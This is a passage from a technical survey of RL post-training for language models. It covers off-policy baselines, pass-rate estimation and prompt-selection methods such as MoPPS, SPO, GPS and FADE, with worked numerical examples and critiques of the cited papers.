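If a different policy $\mu$ generates the responses, the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ is $\sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\,\nabla\pi(y \mid x)/\pi(y \mid x)$. The probabilities no longer cancel, so this average is generally not zero and the baseline affects the expected update.

A policy with only two possible answers makes the effect easy to calculate. Let it choose the correct answer with probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is its only parameter. The derivative of the log-probability is $1-p$ for the correct answer and $-p$ for the wrong one. At the current success rate of 0.6, these are 0.4 and −0.6. The current policy's own responses average $0.6(0.4) - 0.4(0.6) = 0$. Responses from a sampling policy with a success rate of 0.4 average $0.4(0.4) - 0.6(0.6) = -0.2$, and the expected update is

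$$0.4(1-b)(0.4) + 0.6(-b)(-0.6) = 0.16 + 0.2b.$$

A higher baseline makes this update larger because the old batch contains too many wrong answers, and a higher baseline penalises them more.

One remedy is to multiply each response's update by its probability ratio, as GRPO does for each token. With exact ratios, the expected update is again 0.24 for every baseline. But the ratio for a whole response is the product of its token ratios, often thousands of them, so it can vary enormously. Many methods therefore limit it, and the table includes a version that truncates ratios above 1.

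| Baseline | Fresh responses | Old responses, no ratio | Old responses, exact ratio | Old responses, ratio truncated at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.168 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.192 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.208 |

In the two-answer example, the baseline that reproduces the true gradient without any ratio is $1-p$. The sampling policy's rate gives the right update only because both values happen to be 0.4.

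*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) explains the last column. Truncation removes part of the update for responses that are more likely under the current policy than under the sampling policy. In the example, the correct answer has a ratio of 1.5, which truncation cuts to 1. A positive baseline then adds a term to the update that raises the probability of these responses, which makes the policy more deterministic. A negative baseline lowers their probability and keeps the policy closer to the sampling policy.

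Over a short lag the effect is small. If the sampling policy's success rate is 0.59 instead of 0.4, the expected update without a ratio is $0.236 + 0.01b$, which changes by only about 2% as $b$ goes from 0.1 to 0.6. Longer lags can unbalance the loss even when a group's advantages sum to zero. *ASymPO* (2026) points out that the loss multiplies each advantage by a log-probability under the current policy, so the terms for correct and wrong responses no longer balance once their log-probabilities diverge.

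### Lower or higher than the pass rate

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, work out the final policy when training uses responses from one fixed sampling policy, without probability ratios. They assume each response has its own adjustable parameter. If the baseline is below the sampling policy's success rate, the final policy is at least as good as the sampling policy. As the baseline rises towards that rate, the final policy keeps fewer distinct responses.

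Suppose the sampling policy writes one correct response 30% of the time, another correct response 10% of the time, and a wrong one 60% of the time. Arnal and colleagues' formula gives these final probabilities:

| Baseline | Common correct response | Rare correct response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
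| 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every baseline from 0 to 0.4 leads to a success rate of 1, but the higher baselines in this range eliminate the rarer solution. Above 0.4, the result can also depend on where training started. If the sampling policy spread its wrong responses over twelve answers, each with probability 0.05, a baseline of 0.6 could leave all the probability on one wrong answer.

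This reverses the ranking for fresh responses, where the current policy's success rate of 0.6 was the least noisy of the three baselines and the reference policy's 0.1 was the noisiest. Here, 0.6 is the riskiest baseline, while 0.1 is safe and preserves both solutions. However, very low baselines slow training, and real runs replace their responses long before they reach these limits.

Arnal and colleagues also tested the method, AsymRE, on simple simulated choice problems and by training Llama 8B and Qwen 3B models on reasoning tasks. They conclude that a baseline somewhat below the average reward works best when responses are old. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared AsymRE with GRPO on seven mathematics benchmarks, with less clear results. AsymRE had the higher average, 48.4% to 46.4%, but GRPO scored higher on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 (by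 4.3 points) and the 2023 problems from AMC, another American competition.

Decugis and colleagues list AsymRE among the methods with the same objective as Dr. GRPO, but the objectives match only for fresh responses. Their appendix adds the offset to the baseline, whereas Arnal and colleagues subtract it. With the subtraction, groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong no longer have zero advantages. If the baseline is 0.1 below the pass rate, every response in an all-wrong group has an advantage of +0.1, so training makes those wrong responses more likely.

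Le Roux and colleagues found that a baseline above the pass rate worked best. They trained Llama 3 8B on stored responses to GSM8K and MATH problems and varied the baseline to change the correct responses' share of the total weight. Accuracy was highest when that share was about 10–20%. A baseline equal to the pass rate always gives correct responses half the weight. On a 0-to-1 reward scale, the best baselines were about 0.3 to 0.5 for a dataset with 10% correct responses, and 0.8 to 0.9 for one with 50%.

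They probably disagree because their method, TOPR, truncates the probability ratios of wrong responses at 1. As the policy becomes less likely to write a wrong response, its ratio approaches zero and it stops affecting the update. AsymRE has no such mechanism, so a high baseline would keep lowering the probability of old failures indefinitely. When Le Roux and colleagues removed the ratios, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, with most responses lacking the required answer format.

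That run used rewards of 1 and −1 with no baseline, which is equivalent to a baseline of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale. About two thirds of the responses were correct, so 0.5 was below the average pass rate. But it was above the pass rate of every prompt that the sampling policy solved less than half the time, which may have contributed to the collapse. Some of the benefit in the TOPR result may come from emphasising hard prompts, because raising a single baseline for all prompts gives the hard ones a larger share of the total weight.

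### Baselines with a reference penalty

A penalty for leaving the reference policy changes which baseline is correct. In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) prove that, without ratios for whole responses, a model that has reached the optimal policy stays there when trained on another policy's responses only if training uses both this penalty and a baseline equal to the optimal value $V^*$.

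The earlier formula for the reward implies that, under the optimal policy, the reward minus the penalty term $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $V^*$ for every response. Subtracting $V^*$ therefore makes every advantage zero, so the update is zero whichever policy generated the responses. Any other baseline gives all responses the same non-zero advantage, and with old responses the resulting updates do not average to zero.

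For the example prompt with $\beta = 0.3$, $V^*$ is 0.39 and the optimal policy's success rate is 0.76. In the two-answer model, if responses come from a sampling policy with a success rate of 0.4, training would settle at a success rate of 0.61 with a baseline of 0.1 and 0.87 with a baseline of 0.6. This dependence on the baseline also explains why OAPL's mismatched coefficients can change what the model learns.

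A trainer does not have to know $V^*$ in advance. Cao and colleagues subtract the group's average reward with the penalty included, which equals $V^*$ when the policy is optimal. The ordinary pass rate leaves out the penalty, so it is not guaranteed to equal $V^*$ even then. The argument also requires that a given response always lead to the same outcome, so it can fail for agents whose tools return random results.

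Lowering the baseline by $\delta$ adds $\delta\,\nabla\log\pi$ to the update for every stored response, right or wrong. The added term is ordinary supervised training on the sampling policy's output. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) gives the same decomposition. In the two-answer example, lowering the baseline from 0.4 to 0.1 changes the update by $0.3 \times (-0.2) = -0.06$, which pulls the current policy back towards the sampling policy.

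Cao and colleagues show that this pull can help when the stored responses cover only a small part of what a policy could write. They tested it on a decision problem with six steps, each with a reward of 1 or −1, and 64 possible paths. The sampling policy took the better action 97% of the time, and the data consisted of 128 groups of eight paths. The shortfall is the optimal policy's penalised score minus the trained policy's.

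| Amount subtracted from the baseline | Median shortfall |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.366 |
| 0.004 | 0.0027 |
| 0.039 (the value from their theory) | 0.0002 |
| 0.309 | 0.0041 |
| Imitation only | 0.057 |

Without the shift, the policy put a lot of probability on actions that never appeared in the data, because the loss did not penalise them. Even a tiny shift prevented this, but a large one made the policy copy the sampling policy's mistakes. In a similar test, the unshifted version still had the problem with a million groups. When the optimal policy often needed actions that the sampling policy rarely took, however, the shift made almost no difference. The shortfall was 0.77 with the shift and 0.78 without it.

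These experiments used exact calculations and a separate parameter for every decision. A language model shares its parameters across prompts and usually gets new responses during training, so its best shift could be quite different.

### Which policy each use needs

| Use of the success rate | Policy it should describe | Effect of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, fresh responses | Any policy; the current policy's rate is usually close to the least noisy | More noise, same average gradient |
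| Baseline, old responses with exact ratios | Any policy | More noise, same average gradient |
| Baseline, old responses without ratios or a reference penalty | Sampling policy, with the baseline set somewhat below its rate | Too high risks losing correct solutions; too low slows training |
| Baseline, old responses with truncated ratios | No settled rule; above the sampling policy's pass rate in the TOPR experiments | Changes the average update |
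| Baseline, old responses with a reference penalty | Optimal policy, through $V^*$ | Moves the end point of training |
| Weight recalculated during training | Current policy | Changes the objective |
| Selection of prompts | Current policy | Gives some prompts no weight |
| Fixed coefficient in the loss | Optimal policy, calculated from the reference policy's rate | Changes the objective |

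## Estimating a moving success rate from a few samples

A trainer who knows which policy's success rate a method needs still has to estimate it, usually from eight or sixteen responses. An estimate from so few responses is noisy, and the policy may have changed by the time the trainer uses the estimate. Adding older responses reduces the noise but makes the estimate more out of date.

### The error in a pass rate

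Suppose first that the policy does not change. The pass rate of $n$ independent responses has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the success rate. For the example prompt at its current success rate of 0.6, eight responses give a standard error of 0.17, so a pass rate of 0.4 or 0.8 would not be unusual. Reducing the error to 0.05 takes 96 responses. At a success rate of 0.1, eight responses give a smaller standard error of 0.11, but this is larger than the rate itself, and many groups contain no correct response.

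A pass rate of zero is a poor estimate for a prompt that the model may solve occasionally. The usual remedy is to start from a prior, a distribution over the success rates that seem plausible before any responses arrive. The convenient choice is a Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, which act like $a$ earlier successes and $b$ earlier failures. After $s$ correct responses out of $n$, the updated distribution is Beta$(a+s,\,b+n-s)$, with mean

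$$\hat p = \frac{a+s}{a+b+n}.$$

Setting $a=b=1$ treats all success rates as equally likely before sampling. The estimate is then 0.1 after zero correct out of eight, 0.6 after five and 0.9 after eight. The distribution also measures the remaining uncertainty. After eight failures, the success rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.28.

A prior helps only where it is roughly right. At a true success rate of 0.6, this flat prior cuts the typical error from 0.17 to 0.14, but at 0.01 it raises the error from 0.04 to 0.10 because the estimate can never fall below 0.1. Real success rates cluster near 0 and 1, so a prior fitted to the dataset should do better.

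Estimating pass@k needs a different correction. Putting the pass rate into $1-(1-\hat p)^k$ gives an answer that is too low on average, because the function is concave. The standard unbiased estimator, for $c$ correct responses out of $n$, is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k},$$

the share of all possible sets of $k$ responses that contain at least one correct one. With one correct response in eight and $k=4$, 35 of the 70 possible sets include it, so the estimate is 0.5, compared with 0.41 from the simple formula. The estimator requires $k \le n$. No unbiased estimator exists for larger $k$, since the expected value of any function of $c$ is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $n$, and pass@k has degree $k$.

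### Estimates from mixed groups only

The pass rate is unbiased over all groups, but not over the mixed groups that remain after a trainer discards the unanimous ones. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* derives the size of the error. Over all groups of size $G$, the average pass rate is $p$. All-correct groups contribute $p^G$ to that average and all-wrong groups contribute nothing. Subtracting $p^G$ and dividing by the probability of a mixed group gives

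$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p \mid \text{mixed}] = \frac{p-p^G}{1-p^G-(1-p)^G}.$$

This is above $p$ for prompts with success rates below one half and below $p$ for the others. A similar calculation gives the average advantage of correct and wrong responses. The table shows both results for groups of eight, before division by the standard deviation.

| True success rate | Average pass rate in mixed groups | Correct response: true advantage / average estimate | Wrong response: true advantage / average estimate |
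|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.176 | 0.90 / 0.79 | −0.10 / −0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.594 | 0.40 / 0.36 | −0.60 / −0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.824 | 0.10 / 0.17 | −0.90 / −0.79 |

Correct answers to hard prompts get too little credit, correct answers to very easy prompts get too much, and wrong answers to easy prompts get too small a penalty. The paper argues that the model therefore learns too little from hard prompts and over-exploits easy ones.

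The formulas support a weaker conclusion. A correct response to the hard prompt would average 0.79 even if the trainer kept every group, because its own reward counts towards its baseline. A higher learning rate offsets this effect, as with Dr. GRPO. Discarding groups instead distorts the common outcomes, failures on hard prompts and successes on easy ones.

Discarding unanimous groups also doesn't change each prompt's relative weight in the average update. Those groups add nothing to the update anyway, and replacing them with mixed groups from other prompts only makes the whole step larger. The relative weights do change if the trainer keeps resampling the same prompt until its group is mixed. The prompt with a success rate of 0.1 would then count 1.76 times as much as before, and one with a rate of 0.6 would count 1.02 times as much.

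An experiment in the paper gives little direct support either. Prompts on which Qwen3-4B-Base had exactly one correct response out of eight, 50 from each of two datasets, were measured again with 128 responses. If a pass rate of 1/8 usually overstated the success rate, most prompts should have scored below 1/8 the second time. Only 24 of the 50 did in one dataset and 15 of the 50 in the other. The theorem describes what happens to prompts of a given difficulty, but a trainer has only the pass rate and must infer the difficulty from it, which requires a prior.

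### Weighting by training history

The paper's remedy, history-aware adaptive difficulty weighting (HA-DW), compares each prompt with the model's recent average. It keeps a running estimate $C$ of the accuracy of whole batches and multiplies each advantage by

$$\lambda\,e^{\pm|\hat p - C|}.$$

The sign is positive for correct responses to prompts with pass rates below $C$ and for wrong responses to prompts above it, and negative for the rest. With $C=0.5$, $\lambda=1.3$ and one correct response in eight, the correct response's advantage is multiplied by 1.89 and each wrong response's by 0.89. The running average moves by a fraction equal to its recent standard deviation, so it responds slowly to new results after a steady period.

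HA-DW raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 0.9 to 2.9 points across three models and three training algorithms. In five runs with Qwen3-4B-Base, it raised accuracy on every benchmark, by 1.4 to 3.2 points. It also lengthened responses, and when both methods could generate only 120 million tokens, its lead on that model fell from 2.2 points to 1.5. When the researchers reversed some rewards on hard prompts, the lead fell to 0.6 points.

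These gains probably come more from the new weights than from a less biased estimate. Doubling the group size to 16 cuts the error in the average pass rate at $p=0.1$ from 0.076 to 0.023, but raised average accuracy by only half a point. Replacing $C$ with a fixed threshold of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 kept most of the improvement, so the history added less than a point. Accuracy also rose from 47.4% at $\lambda=1.0$ to 48.7% at $\lambda=1.3$, which is hard to explain because $\lambda$ multiplies every advantage equally and the Adam optimiser largely cancels such a factor.

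### Reusing old responses

Reusing old responses takes little compute, but once the policy changes, they measure the success rate of an earlier version. With 150,000 prompts and batches of 256, an average prompt comes up once every 586 steps. A trainer can combine several visits by multiplying the weight of all earlier responses by a discount $\lambda$ at each new visit. The table gives the typical error of such an estimate by the next visit, for a success rate near 0.5 and eight responses per visit.

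| Discount | Policy unchanged | Success rate rises 0.02 per visit | Success rate rises 0.05 per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (latest visit only) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

Estimating from a long history of samples works best when a prompt's success rate is stable and worst when it is improving quickly, so using the same discount on older samples for every prompt is a compromise.

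MoPPS (model predictive prompt selection), the method Qu and colleagues proposed in 2025, accepts that compromise. It assumes that each prompt's success rate changes slowly and independently of the others, and stores a Beta distribution for each one. After a visit with $s$ correct responses out of $n$, the parameters become

$$\alpha' = \lambda\alpha+(1-\lambda)\alpha_0+s, \qquad \beta' = \lambda\beta+(1-\lambda)\beta_0+n-s,$$

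where $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ are the starting values, normally 1. Suppose training visits the example prompt when its success rate is 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, and gets one, three and five correct responses out of eight. With $\lambda=0.5$, the estimates are 0.20, 0.32 and 0.48. Without a discount, the last estimate would be 0.38.

To choose a batch, MoPPS draws a random value from each candidate's distribution and selects the prompts whose values are closest to 0.5. The randomness means that prompts with uncertain estimates are occasionally selected. But the discount applies only when a prompt is used in training, so a record that is 500 steps old counts as much as one from the previous step.

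Qu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that depends on the previous error and how fast the success rate changes. Applied repeatedly, the bound settles above 0.5, so in the long run it guarantees no more accuracy than always guessing 0.5. The experimental evidence is stronger. The rank correlation between predicted and measured pass rates (1 if both order the prompts identically, 0 if the orders are unrelated) stayed above 0.5 on mathematics, number puzzles and geometry.

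That figure probably understates how good the predictions are, because the pass rates used to check them are noisy too. In a batch whose true success rates have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, even perfect predictions would have a Pearson correlation of only 0.78 with pass rates measured from eight responses per prompt.

The estimates were good enough for choosing prompts. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 51.8% on five mathematics benchmarks with MoPPS, 52.0% with dynamic sampling and 48.6% with random selection. MoPPS required 737,000 generated responses, the same as random selection, while dynamic sampling required 2.9 million.

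### Discounting by how far the policy has moved

Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, tie the discount to the policy itself. Their method, SPO, also keeps a Beta distribution for each prompt, but draws only one response per visit and multiplies the old counts by

$$\rho = 2^{-D/D_{\text{half}}},$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence between the current policy and the one that last answered the prompt. The old evidence loses half its weight when $D$ reaches $D_{\text{half}}$. Suppose the record stands at two successes and six failures, an estimate of 0.25, and the new response is correct. The estimate rises to 0.33 if the policy has not moved, 0.40 if $D=D_{\text{half}}$ and 0.50 if $D$ is twice that. (SPO also sets upper and lower limits on $\rho$, which this example ignores.)

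Discounting old evidence by the policy's divergence $D$, as SPO does, handles long gaps better than a fixed discount per visit. It also has some mathematical backing. If $D$ covers whole responses, the success rate cannot change by more than $\sqrt{D/2}$, so a divergence of 0.02 limits the change to 0.1. But a large divergence does not imply a large change in the success rate. A policy can adopt a new writing style without becoming any more accurate, and SPO would then discard evidence that was still good.

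SPO subtracts a baseline estimated before the new response arrives, so errors in the estimate add noise to the gradient without biasing it. SPO also uses this estimate, $\hat p$, to sample prompts in proportion to $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}+0.05$, and errors in this step change the objective. A prompt with an estimate of 0.5 is sampled eleven times as often as one with an estimate of 0 or 1. If the model has begun to solve a hard prompt whose estimate is still near 0, it may therefore be a long time before that prompt is sampled again and its estimate corrected.

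Xu and Ding start each record with eight responses from the initial policy. In a run with Qwen3-8B and a Python tool, the baseline removed nearly half the variance of the raw rewards. Average accuracy on five mathematics competitions was 56.0%, compared with 55.7% for GRPO. The gap was wider when the most common of 32 answers was used, with 63.8% against 60.4%.

The paper also simulates a system that doesn't have to wait for whole groups, which fills a batch 4.35 times as fast. Some of that speed comes from keeping the first 24 of 48 responses to finish. If hard problems take longer, as they did in the PACE experiments, their records would get the fewest updates.

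### Learning from other prompts

MoPPS and SPO learn about a prompt only from attempts at that prompt. In *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to remove that limit with GPS (generalizable predictive prompt selection). The method assumes that results on some prompts help predict success on others with related text.

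GPS trains a small network alongside the policy. One part of the network compresses the recent history of prompts and rewards into a set of numbers that describe the policy's current state. Another part uses those numbers and an embedding, which is a numerical representation of a prompt's text, to predict the policy's success rate on that prompt. If the policy starts solving more algebra problems, the network can raise its predictions for algebra problems the policy has never trained on.

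The paper proves that the best possible predictor using the whole history has an error no larger than that of the best one using a single prompt's history, because extra information cannot make an ideal predictor worse. The theorem does not guarantee that a small network trained on a few hundred steps will use the information well.

GPS ranked prompts more accurately than MoPPS. The table compares training with each method on 40,300 competition problems, showing the trained models' average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and the total running time.

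| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 54.9%, 16 hours | 65.5%, 40 hours |
| MoPPS | 55.4%, 17 hours | 65.9%, 42 hours |
| GPS | 56.5%, 16 hours | 67.4%, 49 hours |
| Dynamic sampling | 56.5%, 30 hours | 67.0%, 77 hours |

GPS also chooses prompts that differ from one another and from the previous batch, and removing this rule substantially lowered accuracy on a number puzzle, so better prediction explains only part of its lead over MoPPS. After training, its predictions still correlated with success rates on most unseen benchmarks, but the correlation was weaker on subjects far from the training data.

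### A fast ability and a slow difficulty

GPS leaves its network to work out which parts of a success rate change quickly. Duncun, Ellison and colleagues (2026), in *FADE*, build the separation into the model. (Their factored ability–difficulty filter has no connection with the similarly named paper by Decugis and colleagues.) At step $t$, the predicted log-odds of success on prompt $i$ are

$$\ln\frac{p_{i,t}}{1-p_{i,t}} = z_i\cdot\theta_t - b_i.$$

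Here $z_i$ is a list of 32 numbers computed once from the prompt's embedding, $\theta_t$ is the policy's ability on each of those 32 dimensions, and $b_i$ is the prompt's difficulty. With a single ability shared by all prompts, this would be the Rasch model.

Suppose the two prompts from the item response theory example, with difficulties of 1 and 3, have the same $z$. If later results on similar prompts raise the ability term from 1.4 to 1.9, the predicted success rate rises from 0.60 to 0.71 for the easier prompt and from 0.17 to 0.25 for the harder one, even if neither prompt has appeared in training.

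At each step, the filter shrinks the ability estimates to 82% of their previous values and increases their uncertainty, which lets them change quickly. It then corrects them with the results on all 256 prompts in the batch. Finally, it adjusts the difficulties of those prompts, giving earlier evidence 98.5% of its previous weight.

To make these updates fast, the filter treats each group's result as a measurement of log-odds with normally distributed error. For a group of eight responses, the measurement's precision (one over the variance) is 2.0 when the predicted success rate is 0.5 and 1.2 when it is 0.95, so a surprising result on a nearly mastered prompt moves the ability estimates less. The calculation takes about half a millisecond per step.

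Duncun and colleagues tested the predictions on 2,048 prompts during a GRPO run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Of the methods in the table, PCL trains a separate model to predict success from the prompt, while VIP, DPS and CDAS keep a record for each prompt. Compute time is in hours on an A100 GPU.

| Method | Error | Rank correlation, first epoch | Rank correlation, third epoch | Rank correlation, whole run | Cost |
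|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight fresh responses | 0.073 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 42.8 |
| SPO | 0.127 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 28.4 |
| PCL | 0.201 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 6.90 |
| VIP | 0.160 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| DPS | 0.164 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| CDAS | 0.153 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| FADE | 0.118 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.06 |

FADE's advantage is largest in the first epoch, when most prompts have been visited at most once. The pattern was the same with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, where the error was 0.102 for FADE, 0.119 for SPO and 0.065 for fresh responses. The comparison omits MoPPS and GPS, so it does not show whether the split into ability and difficulty works better than a network shared across prompts.

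The paper defines the error column as the squared difference from the pass rate of eight reference responses. But the expected squared difference between the pass rates of two samples of eight from the same policy is at most 0.0625, which is less than the 0.073 in the first row. The numbers make more sense as squared differences from single responses, since the paper also calls the score "sample-level". If so, a perfect prediction would score about 0.065, and the typical error in the estimated success rate would be 0.09 for fresh responses, 0.23 for FADE and 0.31 for DPS.

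The accuracy results come from adding FADE's estimates to existing methods: GRESO, which skips prompts based on their past rewards, and GVM and VIP, which vary the number of responses per prompt. Scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks. GRPO with random selection scored 37.0% on Qwen and 12.9% on Llama.

| Method | Qwen, own estimates | Qwen, best per-prompt tracker tested | Qwen, FADE | Llama, own estimates | Llama, FADE |
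|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter from *DAPO* | 38.8% | 39.7% | 40.6% | 13.9% | 15.3% |
| PCL | 35.0% | 36.7% | 37.9% | 13.4% | 14.7% |
| GRESO | 39.1% | 40.1% | 41.2% | 15.2% | 16.6% |
| VIP | 41.4% | – | 43.4% | 13.1% | 14.6% |
| GVM | 42.7% | 44.0% | 45.5% | 12.3% | 14.1% |

GVM normally uses part of its budget to generate extra responses for measuring prompt difficulty. With Llama, which failed most of those attempts, this made GVM perform worse than random selection.

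### Doubts about the filter

Several details in *FADE* are inconsistent. The stated budget is 1.44 million responses, but 450 steps with 256 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt make only 0.92 million. Those steps would also cover just 77% of the 150,000 training prompts, yet the tracking results span three epochs. PCL scored two points below random selection on Qwen, whereas in the GPS experiments it scored about one point above it on both models. The two sets of experiments used different models and data, but a weak PCL baseline would exaggerate FADE's advantage.

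A more basic problem is that the filter's ability term, $z_i\cdot\theta_t$, cannot represent a policy improving on every prompt at once. The filter centres the embeddings before computing the 32 numbers in $z_i$ for each prompt, so each number, and therefore the whole term, averages zero over the dataset. Ability can then raise the predicted log-odds for some prompts only by lowering them for others. To represent a general improvement, the filter would have to lower thousands of separate difficulties, which change slowly and only when training visits each prompt. Adding one ability shared by all prompts would fix this, but the published equations have no such term.

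The ablations suggest that both parts of the model help. On Qwen, removing the abilities reduced the rank correlation from 0.82 to 0.65, removing the difficulties reduced it to 0.71, and giving both the same memory reduced it to 0.74. Replacing the embeddings with random numbers hurt almost as much as removing the abilities, so the benefit depends on prompts with similar text requiring similar skills. The ablations did not test the obvious simpler alternative of one shared ability. Duncun and colleagues argue that it would be inadequate because algebra improved quickly in their run while geometry lagged.

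A trainer can also share evidence between prompts by linking each one to its nearest neighbours in embedding space and moving its estimated success rate towards theirs. If two similar geometry problems have success rates of 0.8 and 0.2 because one contains a trap, moving both estimates halfway to their average gives 0.65 and 0.35. Duncun and colleagues object that this shrinks the difference a trainer most needs to preserve, and that estimating each prompt's difficulty separately would keep it. Their objection is sound for heavy smoothing, but their experiments include no graph method, and a trainer could smooth only the changes since each prompt was last sampled.

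### How long levels and order last

Duncun and colleagues designed FADE around an observation from one GRPO run on the NuminaMath dataset. Pass rates lost their correlation with earlier pass rates within about 100 steps, while the order of prompts within a skill stayed correlated for hundreds of steps. This can happen because a general improvement raises every success rate without changing which prompt is harder. In the earlier item response theory example, training raised the success rate on one prompt from 0.10 to 0.60 and on a harder one from 0.015 to 0.17, so the old rates were far too low but still ranked the prompts correctly.

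Other work supports both parts of this account, though not the specific time scales. In a GRPO run by Xu and Ding, the share of responses in unanimous groups rose from about 60% to over 80%, so many success rates must have moved towards 0 or 1. In 2025, Qu and colleagues tested a version of MoPPS that chose prompts using only the starting model's pass rates. It worked reasonably well early in training, but accuracy later declined. Fixed pass rates would fail in this way if success rates moved, even if the prompts' ranking stayed the same, because the prompts that began near 0.5 would no longer be near it.

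BASIS provides the best independent evidence that the ranking of prompts by difficulty persists during training. It shifts the reference policy's log-odds by the same amount for every prompt, which cannot change their ranking. Its estimates were still more accurate than the pass rates of eight fresh responses, so the reference policy's ranking must have contained a lot of information about the partly trained policy, at least in that run.

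How much drift matters depends on how the estimate is used. Training on prompts from easy to hard requires only their order, so a trainer can measure it once and update it occasionally. Baselines, weight functions and filters that aim for a success rate of 0.5 also need the rate itself. A modest error does little harm to a baseline. In the earlier example of a rise from 0.2 to 0.6 over 300 steps, an estimate 100 steps old is about 0.13 too low by the end, which adds 0.018 to a mean squared advantage of 0.24. An estimate 300 steps old is 0.4 too low and adds 0.16.

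Measuring these time scales properly would take more responses than most runs collect. Suppose the prompts within one skill have success rates that average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Even if the policy had not changed, two sets of pass rates, each based on eight responses per prompt, would correlate at only about 0.6. With 64 responses per prompt, the correlation would be 0.92, and a drop in correlation over later steps would be much easier to attribute to training.

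## Whether models agree on which prompts are hard

Models broadly agree on which prompts are easy and which are hard, but they often disagree about individual prompts and about how often a prompt gets solved. This matters because another model's pass rates often take less compute to measure than the current policy's. For example, a smaller model can answer the whole training set before the run begins. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) filters its data using two models in place of the policy. It drops questions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solves in at least 15 of 16 attempts and questions that a stronger Qwen3 model consistently fails, since the latter are often ambiguous or mislabelled.

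### Ranking and level

A stand-in can mislead a trainer by ranking prompts differently from the policy, or by ranking them the same way but solving them much more or less often than the policy does. Suppose a trainer picks prompts that the stand-in solves half the time. The table assumes that both models' log-odds of success are normally distributed across prompts with a standard deviation of 3, and that the stand-in's average is zero. The last two columns give the chance that the policy produces a mixed group of eight.

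| Policy compared with the stand-in | Chosen prompts | Random prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Same ranking, same average | 99% | 57% |
| Same ranking, log-odds lower by 2 | 64% | 49% |
| Same ranking, log-odds lower by 4 | 14% | 31% |
| Correlation of 0.6, same average | 66% | 57% |

With a gap of 4, the policy solves the chosen prompts only 2% of the time, so the trainer would do better to pick at random. The trainer can easily correct this kind of error by measuring the policy's average on one batch and shifting all the predictions by the same amount, as in the item response approach. Shifting them doesn't fix a wrong ranking, so the main question is how far the rankings agree.

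### Evidence for a shared ranking

The largest body of results comes from *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, which fits Rasch difficulties to six datasets using between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each. The paper sorts each dataset's questions into ten equal bins by difficulty and tests Qwen3 models, which were not used in the fit. Their accuracy falls consistently from the easiest bin to the hardest.

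This shows that the broad ordering carries over to new models, but it is a lenient test. Each bin contains between about 76 and 1,200 questions, and averaging over them hides disagreements about particular questions. Even if a new model's difficulties had a correlation of only 0.4 with the fitted ones, their average would climb from 0.7 standard deviations below the mean in the easiest bin to 0.7 above it in the hardest. *Agent-RewardBench* (2025) reports a similar result with coarser groups. It used three small models to sort its items into easy, medium and hard, and other models did progressively worse from the easy group to the hard one.

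Comparisons of individual items show moderate agreement. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), seven models' scores on 58 word puzzles had an average pairwise rank correlation of 0.457. Qwen models agreed more with each other than with models from other developers. *RELIC* (2025), which tests whether models can determine if a string fits a given grammar, found that most models agreed on the hard cases even among grammars of similar size. The exceptions were GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4.1-mini, probably because both tended to answer that the string fit.

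Models also often make the same mistakes. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one leaderboard and 60% on another, roughly double the baseline rate or more in each case. More accurate models agreed more. This suggests that some questions mislead many models in the same way, but it doesn't measure how often two models fail the same question.

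*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measures how often 67 models all fail the same question. In open-ended mathematics and coding, the share of questions that every model failed was 2.5 to 8.3 times what correlations between pairs of models would imply. Multiple-choice tests had almost no questions that every model failed, probably because some model is likely to guess right. The science benchmark GPQA had such questions when models wrote free answers but not when they picked from options.

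Agreement between models about which prompts are impossible has limited use for a trainer. A stand-in model can help exclude those prompts, but the trainer also has to choose among the prompts that the policy sometimes solves.

### Where individual models disagree

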